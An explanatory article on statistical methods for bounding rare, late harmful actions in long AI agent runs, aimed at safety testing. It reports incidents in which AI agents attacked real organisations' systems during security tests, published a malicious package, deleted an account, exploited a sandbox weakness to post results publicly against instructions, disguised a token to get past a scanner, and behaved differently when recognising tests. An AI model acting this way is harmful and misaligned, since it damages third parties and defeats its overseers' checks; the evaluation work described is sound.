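# Statistical methods for detecting rare harmful actions that appear late in long AI agent runs

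## Why ordinary tests miss rare and late failures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It takes an action, such as issuing a command, opening a file or calling some other software tool, and uses the result to choose its next action. Developers and outside evaluators test agents before release by setting them tasks in controlled environments and examining what they did. These tests work well for frequent behaviour, but they can easily miss a harmful action that occurs once in ten thousand attempts or only after many hours of work. An evaluator who has seen no failures therefore has to work out how much evidence of safety that provides.

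A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end (other writers call it a rollout or a trajectory). A run consists of *steps*, each a single action and the reasoning the model wrote before it. The *transcript* is the stored record of the run's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. A *scenario* is one task and its environment. Testers usually run the same scenario several times because a model's output is partly random, so two runs can end differently. The *event* is the harmful action that a tester wants to count. Few teams can read all their transcripts, so most rely on a *monitor*, which is an automated classifier or a second language model that reads transcripts and flags suspected events.

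### How long runs last now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much work an agent can take on. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve relating that time to an agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

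These are hours of human work, not the agent's running time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The exact figures are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

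Failed runs matter at least as much in planning a safety test as successful ones, and a time horizon doesn't indicate how long they will last. An agent that cannot solve its task may keep trying until it reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Some agents now have no natural stopping point. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), for example, is a guide to agents that run indefinitely across many sessions and decide for themselves when to act. A tester has to choose when to stop such a run, and any later behavior goes untested.

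### Four incidents during cybersecurity tests

The best-documented late failures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, and a much longer analysis. The four incidents comprise seven runs, because one of them occurred in four runs of the same scenario. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

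All seven were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model plays a part in a fictional story and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a secret, the flag. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. But the machines were on the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

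Anthropic numbered the actions in the transcripts, so readers can see how far into a run each event happened. Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It reached the real internet at action 30, and by about action 67 it had settled on a plan to publish a malicious software package in a public repository and wait for its target to install it. It then spent most of the run getting the package published, which happened at about action 1,400. Fifteen outside machines then installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

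An internal research model worked on its assigned target for the first 471 actions. The test environment then shut the target machine down, because someone had configured it to run for only 24 hours. The model noticed at action 486. It tested whether the internet it could see was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and from action 772 tried to break into neighbouring machines. At action 1,238 it recognised a real company and stopped. The run ended at action 1,329.

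In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent more than 1,800 actions attacking its assigned target without finding the flag. At action 1,816 it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Within about a hundred actions it had downloaded user records and deleted an account. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it from quitting. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it gained administrator access to an outside party's machine.

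| Model | Actions in the run | First departure from the intended test | Main harm begins | Share of the run elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | Action 30: reaches the internet | About action 1,400 | 74% |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | Action 486: finds its target gone | Action 772 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | Action 1,816: finds the real company | Action 1,816 | 88% |

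The gap between the third and fourth columns varies enormously. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between its first departure and the publication of the package, and the transcript contained plain warnings in that interval. At action 82, the model wrote in its reasoning that the upload would be an unacceptable real-world attack if the repository were real, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Someone watching for unexpected internet access would have had most of the run to step in. Opus 4.7 gave almost no such opportunity, because it did 1,800 actions of legitimate work and then began the attack almost as soon as the real company appeared. Early warnings are therefore worth looking for, but a test cannot rely on getting one.

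Nearly all of this detail comes from Anthropic, which has revised its interpretation once. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have relied on a model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed. It now found biased reasoning and recklessness. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, a spokesperson for Irregular said that the firm's investigation was continuing. METR has agreed to conduct an independent one. The action numbers are less open to dispute than the interpretation, since they only record the order of events.

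### Two separate difficulties

Anthropic tests its models for misaligned behaviour before release, but those tests had not revealed anything this severe. Two obstacles could explain this, and they need different remedies.

The effect of rarity is easier to quantify than that of lateness. If an event has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs contain no event is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A typical METR evaluation, which is designed to measure ability rather than catch rare harm, includes six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. If an event occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. Tests can also miss misbehavior that is confined to one scenario. If the agent misbehaves in one out of ten runs of that scenario, six runs of it still have a 53% chance of containing no misbehavior.

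The July review gives a sense of scale. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 from that collection would have missed all six about 96 times out of 100. (A wider search later covered some 481 million transcripts and turned up no further incident as serious.)

The figure of one in 23,500 depends on the mixture of tests Anthropic happened to be running, so it is not the probability that a Claude model does this sort of thing. Four of the six runs came from one scenario, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with similar features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, although an automated tester was actively provoking it. Behaviour can therefore look rare because the agent seldom does it, or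 because the circumstances that bring it out seldom arise in testing. Anthropic's diagnosis leans towards the second explanation. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended scope, and more runs of the old scenarios would not have tested that combination.

Sampling theory gives an upper limit on the event rate that is plausible after a set of runs, even when no events occurred in them. It also gives the number of runs needed to bring that upper limit below a chosen level.

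Unlike rarity, lateness cannot be overcome by adding more short runs. Suppose an agent never causes the event before step 1,000 but causes it in one run out of twenty after that. A tester who stops every run at step 500 would record no events, even after a million runs. The resulting bound would be very tight and correct for the first 500 steps, but it would be wrong to apply it to agents that work for longer.

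A test that stopped the runs in the 2026 transcripts at action 500 would have recorded none of the three harms in the table, and one that stopped them at action 1,000 would have recorded one. At action 500, Mythos 5 was on the internet and had formed its plan but had not published a package. The research model had discovered 14 actions earlier that its target was gone, and Opus 4.7 was doing ordinary, permitted work. The result also depends on which event the tester counts. A tester who counted unexpected internet access would have caught Mythos 5 within the first 30 actions, while one who counted only the release of harmful software would have needed about 1,400.

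Even without a limit, many runs end early because the agent solves its task, so long runs disproportionately involve agents that are stuck. Three of the four incidents began with a stuck agent: Opus 4.7 could not find the flag, the research model had lost its target, and the early Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target and could not quit. The research model's target machine disappeared after 24 hours, so a shorter test would probably never have met that condition. An evaluation full of solvable tasks may therefore provide very little information about late behaviour, however many runs it includes. Anthropic has since begun to adapt its tests to include runs of thousands of turns and tasks that are impossible as specified.

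Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients who leave a study before their outcome is known, handles runs of unequal length. It estimates the risk at each step using only the runs that reached it, so even a large number of short, clean runs doesn't count as evidence that later steps are safe.

Rare failures are even harder to detect when they occur late, because fewer runs last long enough to show them. If one run in ten reaches step 1,000, then only 1,000 of 10,000 runs can show what happens after that step. If a failure occurs in one in 1,000 of those long runs, testers would see it once on average, with a 37% chance of not seeing it at all.

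When a harmful action does occur, a reviewer still has to find it. A 2,000-step transcript takes a long time to read, and the action may take up only a few lines near the end. Because reviewers have limited time, transcript triage uses monitors and deliberate sampling to choose which runs they read. They read the runs most likely to contain a harmful action, plus some that looked harmless, because otherwise they could not estimate what the monitors missed.

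Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. Clinical trials are too small to reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, and often too short to reveal one that takes years to appear, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug reaches the market. They use statistical methods to find combinations of drug and harm that occur together more often than expected. The same calculations can identify tools, instructions or model versions that accompany an agent's harmful actions more often than expected. Such an excess, called a *signal*, is a reason to investigate a possible cause but doesn't establish it.

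## Deciding what to count before the runs begin

A tester who reads the transcripts before defining the event can unintentionally choose a definition that classifies awkward cases in a convenient way. Testers should therefore write down the definition before the first run starts, along with the unit of counting, the rule for ending a run and the event rate that would be acceptable in real use.

### Attempts, completed harm and severity

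OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an unreleased model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one session that OpenAI replayed, every command the model issued was hanging, and it responded with a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. That command also timed out, so nothing happened, and OpenAI judged the incident low severity. The incident would count as an event in a study that counts attempts, but not in one that counts only completed harm.

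Counting attempts is usually better than counting completed harms when the question is about the agent itself. Many tests make completed harm impossible by design. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a cybersecurity exercise, other language models made up the result of every action, so no attack could reach a real system (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Safeguards also lower the count of completed harms without changing what the agent tries to do. In response to OpenAI's account, Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that the fixes mostly caught the attempts and helped the model remember its instructions, but did not remove its inclination to try. Completed harms are the right thing to count when the question is whether the agent and its safeguards are together fit for release.

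One workable rule is that an attempt starts with the first action that would cause the harm if it succeeded, so reasoning about an attack doesn't count. Some events have no single action like this. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's model because one of its commands contained an authentication token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and had its program reassemble them later. Each step could look harmless on its own. The definition has to cover sequences like this and specify which step counts as the time of the event, for instance the one that reassembles the token.

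The choice of severity threshold can change the measured rate by a factor of more than 200. OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and grade 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. In simulated coding work on 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received a flag at grade 1 or 2 on 13.62% of tasks. It received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks, and none at grade 4. Grade 4 also requires a judgement about intention, and Anthropic's reversal over its own incidents suggests that such judgements can be unreliable. Reviewers will agree more easily on consequences, such as whether anyone can restore deleted data.

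Testers must also choose whether to count every event or only the first in each run. When Anthropic replicated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, it counted runs with at least one severely harmful action. Another Anthropic experiment supports that choice. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 transcript near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the named machines were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. This suggests that an agent that has started doing harm tends to continue, so ten violations in one run are much weaker evidence than one violation in each of ten runs. A full list of events is still worth keeping because it shows how much damage a bad run does.

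### Units and clocks

If the unit is the run, the rate is the share of runs that will go wrong, which is usually what a developer needs to know. Published rates often use a smaller unit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give rates per 100,000 replies. They took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra come from the same method and cover only the final turn of each task, so one in 1,600 is not the chance that a whole run contains such behaviour.

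Converting between per-step and per-run rates requires an assumption about how risk is spread across steps. If every step has the same probability *h* of an event, a run of *L* steps contains at least one event with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*L*</sup>. At one event per million steps, about one run in 10,000 contains an event when runs last 100 steps, and about one in 500 when they last 2,000. Risk is often unequal across steps, as in the Opus 4.7 run, which began with 1,800 harmless actions. A per-step average can therefore understate the risk late in a run, which is the risk a tester is looking for.

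Rates per token also make models that write less look worse. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra writes much shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would have a higher rate per token even if both misbehaved equally often per task. Rates per hour suit always-on agents, whose runs have no natural end. The share of scenarios with at least one event is useful when failures cluster, as when one scenario produced four of Anthropic's seven affected runs.

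A tester also needs to record how far into a run each event happened. The total step count can mislead on its own because it doesn't show when the model last lost detail from its working text. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long run reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces older material with a summary, a process called *context compaction*. This happened near actions 870 and 1,690 of the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting the possibility fell to almost nothing after the first compaction, then jumped to about 40% after the second. Actions 880 and 1,700 are far apart in the total count, but each came about 10 actions after a compaction. This is one transcript, but it is reason enough to log the steps since the last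 compaction as well as the total.

Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts to do part of its job, can make a late event look early. If a subagent takes 300 steps and the main transcript records them as a single tool call, an event at step 40 of that transcript may follow more than 300 actions. Counting each subagent's log as a separate run makes things worse, because it adds many short, clean runs to the total. It is better to attach the logs to the parent run and order the steps by timestamp.

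Elapsed hours include time when the agent can't act because it is waiting for a program to finish. Anthropic therefore gave the length of its seven runs in hours of active work. But elapsed time sometimes matters, as with the 24-hour limit on the research model's target machine. Run length can be measured mainly in steps, with timestamps kept for cases like that one.

### When a run ends

The step limit should be at least as high as the longest run anyone will apply the result to. A run can also end before the limit because the agent finishes, gives up, crashes or runs out of time. The tester should record the reason, because a run that stopped early is not evidence about later steps (statisticians call such a run *censored*). Mythos 5's record, for example, ends with a session timeout unrelated to its behaviour. Agents also need a working way to quit. The early Opus 4.6 did not have one,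 and the faulty test software caused part of what it did afterwards.

A monitor that stops runs whenever they look dangerous ends them just before the events the tester wants to count. The tester can instead let the monitor flag runs without interrupting them, in an environment where actions have no real consequences, or count a blocked attempt as an event. The limit on run length must stay fixed once the runs begin, because extending only the suspicious ones would inflate the number of late events.

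### Working back from deployment

An acceptable event rate depends on how often people will run the agent. If each of *N* independent runs has probability *p* of an event, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the expected number is *Np*. At a rate of one in 100,000, the expected number over a million runs is 10, and the chance of no events is about 1 in 22,000.

A developer can divide the number of events it would tolerate by *N* to get the rate that the test has to rule out.

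| Expected events in 1 million runs | Event rate per run | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20 million | 4.9% |

If a harmful action occurs on average once per million runs, there is a 63% chance of at least one occurrence in a million runs. For a harm that must not happen at all, the expected number of events therefore has to be a small fraction of one, which makes the target rate far too low to check by ordinary sampling. The target can be much looser for milder violations. A developer willing to accept 1,000 of them in a million runs only needs to rule out rates above one in 1,000.

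Real tasks do not all carry the same risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) show that if run *i* has its own probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of at least one event is 1 − ∏(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the runs together. When the probabilities are small, this chance depends almost entirely on their sum. A million runs that each fail one time in 100,000 carry about the same total risk as 999,000 perfectly safe runs and 1,000 that each fail one time in a hundred. The two cases are very different to test, though, because in the second a tester can see a failure only if the sample includes some of the dangerous 0.1%.

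Events may also share a cause, such as a misconfigured server that affects thousands of runs on the same day. The expected number is still *Np*, but the events arrive in clumps, so it is more likely that none occur, and when any do, there tend to be more of them.

### Matching the test to real use

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Every bound on an event rate requires a similar assumption about tasks and run lengths, and small departures from it can make the bound badly wrong. In AISI's exercise, GPT-6 Astra violated the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the wording ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate is about 30 times the second, so a bound calculated from the second set of runs would be far too low for users who write the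 first kind of instruction.

The tools in the simulated environment also have to match those in the real one. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without them, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

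The main lesson OpenAI drew from its long-running model was about run length. During limited internal use, OpenAI found behaviour that its existing tests had missed. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its results publicly on GitHub.

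OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can halt it. It also trained the model to retain instructions, because it had found that its models retained them less well in long runs. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that a useful test should reflect the "distribution and horizon length" of real runs, where horizon length means how long the agent works. A short test gives a persistent agent few chances to look for a way around an obstacle, and it ends before the agent starts to lose track of its instructions.

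The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is anecdotal. OpenAI did not publish how many runs lay behind these cases, so nobody can calculate a rate. The new model was also more persistent than its predecessors, and the account doesn't separate the effect of longer runs from that of a different model. An hour-long search for a weakness is not especially long by current standards.

### Models that recognise a test

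Even with the right tasks and run lengths, a test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Models often recognise tests easily. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations and 5.12% of those from simulated deployment. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of test and real transcripts to tell apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest.

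Some models mention in their reasoning that they might be being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that would not issue any assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

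It is less clear whether such awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting experiments. Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The direction of the effect also varies, since a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching or badly because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every run with severe harm involved a model that believed at least part of the situation was fake. A tester therefore cannot assume that the true rate is higher than the measured one, or that it is lower.

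A partial check is to repeat the analysis on runs where the model never mentions a test. When OpenAI did this for its simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 57% fewer grade-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all runs. But Anthropic has said that Mythos 5 does not always say when it is aware of being tested, so the remaining runs may still include some where the model recognized a test.

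### The example campaign

The numbers in the examples below come from an invented test of an agent whose developer expects it to carry out a million runs in real use. A *severe event* is an unauthorised action, attempted or completed, whose damage would be hard to undo, such as deleting another person's data. A *milder violation* is an unauthorised action with limited or reversible effects, such as finding a password and using it without asking. The unit of analysis is the run, and each run counts at most once in each category. Time is measured in steps, including those taken by subagents.

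| Feature of the campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 400 |
| Runs of each scenario | 50 |
| Total runs | 20,000 |
| Step limit | 2,000 |
| Runs that pass step 1,000 | 1,200 (6%) |
| Severe events found | 0 |
| Runs with a confirmed milder violation | 15 (1 in 1,333) |

If the milder violations continued at the same rate, a million runs would contain about 750 of them. The absence of severe events is harder to interpret. If the true rate of severe events were one in 100,000 runs, deployment would produce an average of 10, but the campaign would produce an average of only 0.2 and would contain none 82% of the time.

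The 20,000 runs also cover only 400 scenarios. Suppose the developer drew the scenarios at random from real tasks, and one real task in 400 contains a trap that reliably provokes the agent into a harmful action. There is a 37% chance that none of the scenarios contains the trap, and running each of them 5,000 times instead of 50 would not change that.

Coverage of long runs is even thinner, since the 1,200 runs that pass step 1,000 could come from as few as 24 scenarios. If a severe event occurred in one in 1,000 of these long runs, and never before step 1,000, the overall rate in the campaign would be 6 per 100,000 runs. The same agent would have a rate of 50 per 100,000 in a deployment where half the runs passed step 1,000.

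## How many runs a bound needs

The example campaign produced no severe events in 20,000 runs. An agent that causes one such event per 20,000 runs on average would still produce that result 37% of the time, so the true rate may not be zero. A tester can set an upper bound on the rate by finding the highest rate at which 20,000 clean runs would still be plausible.

### The rule of three

The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the event rate per run. Testers usually treat a result as implausible when it would happen less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that satisfies

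(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the advice for surgeons in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), when some surgeons were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They recommended the rule for samples above 30. At *n* = 30, the rule gives 10%, while the exact answer is 9.5%.

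The bound for the example campaign is 3/20,000, which is 1.5 in 10,000, or about one in 6,700. At that rate, the planned million runs would contain 150 severe events. A bound of one in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean runs, 15 times as many as the campaign had, and a bound of one in 20 million needs 60 million. Only the 1,200 runs that went past step 1,000 count toward the bound for later steps, so that bound is much looser, about 25 in 10,000. A 99% bound is 4.6/*n*, so raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more runs.

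*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. Some researchers split the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper limit after a test with no failures from 3/*n* to 3.7/*n*.

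### Bounds when some runs fail

The usual confidence interval, an estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless when no events are observed, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that medical studies with no adverse events often report no interval for this reason.

The Clopper–Pearson method works for any number of events. If *k* runs out of *n* contain an event, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer events would still have a 5% chance:

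∑<sub>*i*=0…*k*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. When *k* is 0, the equation reduces to the one above. For rare events, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer and is easier to compute. The tester replaces *n* and *p* with the expected number of events, λ = *np*, and solves ∑<sub>*i*=0…*k*</sub> *e*<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*i*</sup>/*i*! = 0.05. The solution depends only on *k*, so a tester can look it up once and divide it by any number of runs to get the bound on *p*.

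| Runs with an event | Poisson limit on the expected number | Clopper–Pearson bound for 20,000 runs, per 10,000 | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.5 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.4 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.1 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 3.9 | 775,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 1.05 million |
| 15 | 23.1 | 11.5 | 2.31 million |

With 20,000 runs, the two methods agree to within a fraction of a percent. They differ more in small samples. For one event in 50 runs, Clopper–Pearson gives 9.1% and Poisson gives 9.5%. The last row corresponds to the campaign's 15 milder violations. The observed rate is 7.5 in 10,000, but the data are compatible with a rate as high as 11.5 in 10,000, so the forecast of 750 violations in a million runs could be too low by about 400.

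### Observing, bounding and comparing rates

If an event occurs on average once in 100,000 runs, a tester who only wants an example to study has a 63% chance of getting at least one from 100,000 runs and a 95% chance from 300,000.

Planning to establish a bound is harder, because a good agent can easily fail the test. Suppose the requirement is a rate below one in 100,000 and the agent's true rate is one in 200,000, half the limit. The chance that 300,000 runs are all clean is 22%. For a 95% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about one in 5.8 million, which is 58 times lower than the limit.

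A tester can reduce the chance of failing an agent whose true rate is below the bound by allowing one event in 474,000 runs, as in the second row of the table. An agent with a true rate of one in a million then passes 92% of the time, compared with 74% under the zero-event rule. The tester has to choose the rule in advance, because adding runs after a failure until the total looks acceptable makes the stated confidence wrong.

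Comparing two agents takes far more data. A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed for each version as

*n* = 6.2 (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where 6.2 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To show that an update has cut a rate from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000, a tester needs about 3.7 million runs of each version. Halving the milder violations from 7.5 in 10,000 would take about 50,000 runs of each, so two campaigns of 20,000 could easily miss it.

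### What prior knowledge adds

Before a test, people usually consider some event rates more likely than others. In Bayesian statistics, the tester states this belief as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the data. The usual choice of prior for a rate is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *r* events in *n* runs, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). The prior therefore acts like earlier data with *a* events in *a* + *b* runs.

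The choice of prior hardly matters when there are thousands of events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that it can dominate the result when there are none. The paper uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. Priors that statisticians regard as neutral give upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on how much weight they put near zero.

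They prefer a prior that reflects actual knowledge. The old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they set the prior mean to 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both assumptions and lowers the upper bound to 0.11%. This prior is equivalent to only 28 patients, but because its *a* is so small, it implies a 50% chance that the true risk is below about one in 700 million. Few doctors would agree to that if asked directly, and much of the reduction in the upper bound depends on it.

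The example campaign gives a similar spread. Each row of the table uses the same 20,000 clean runs.

| Prior | How a tester might justify it | Upper bound per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 9,998) | An earlier, similar agent had 2 severe events in 10,000 runs | 1.6 |
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate is equally likely | 1.5 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | A common "neutral" choice, the Jeffreys prior | 0.96 |
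| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | Another symmetrical choice, weighted towards 0 and 100% | 0.29 |
| Beta(0.042, 27.96) | The contrast-agent prior | 0.10 |

The highest bound is about 15 times the lowest. Anyone who publishes a Bayesian bound after a clean test should therefore also publish the prior and at least one alternative.

Winkler and his co-authors also object to always reporting the cautious end of the range. They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the average of their updated distribution gave 5.3%. The bound's higher false-positive rate made the disorder look less likely, which was less cautious for the baby.

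Combining several rule-of-three bounds also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If a tester tracks 20 kinds of severe harm and sees none in 20,000 runs, adding the 20 separate bounds gives a total of 30 in 10,000. Counting any of the 20 harms as the same event gives a bound of 1.5 in 10,000 from the same runs.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a belief they can justify, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. The calculation then uses whichever compatible prior gives the most pessimistic result.

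Suppose the developer is 80% confident before the campaign that the severe event rate is at most one in a million, and wants to claim that it is at most one in 100,000. The worst compatible prior puts 80% of the probability at one in a million and 20% just above one in 100,000. With this prior, the 20,000 clean runs raise confidence in the claim from 80% to only 83%. Reaching 95% takes about 173,000 clean runs, fewer than the 300,000 from the rule of three. But a developer who starts at 50% needs about 327,000, so using a weak prior belief can require more runs than using none.

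### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of flight software to occur less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that observing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Even then, one failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the rate, with the upper end of the 90% interval about 90 times the lower end.

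They found one exception, for systems that receive an input only rarely in real use. If engineers can test each input quickly, they can cover decades of use in a short test. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to 16 days. Agents mostly lack this advantage, since a ten-hour task takes about ten hours in a simulation too. But agents are easy to copy, and 10,000 copies running in parallel could finish sixty million one-hour runs in about 250 days. If the runs lasted 20 hours, the same test would take nearly 14 years.

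Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees a system work without failure for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> should give it a probability of *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) of working for a further time *t*. A clean record therefore gives only an even chance of another clean period of the same length. If we count runs instead of hours, the example campaign's 20,000 clean runs would give a 2% chance that the next million are also clean. The developer would need 19 million clean runs to raise that chance to 95%.

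A stronger prior would help, but it needs supporting evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered the argument that a developer's methods have worked before. If *n* earlier products were all safe and the next one is comparable, the chance that it is also safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again starting from ignorance. Ten safe agents in a row would give a 92% chance that the eleventh is safe, assuming it resembles the others, but a new model with longer runs and greater persistence may not resemble them.

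Repairs increase the number of runs needed. When a test reveals a failure, the developer usually changes the system, and the change may introduce a new fault. The earlier clean runs then came from a different system. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in a fix except by running the repaired software for a long time without failure. For an agent, this means restarting the count of clean runs after each round of retraining.

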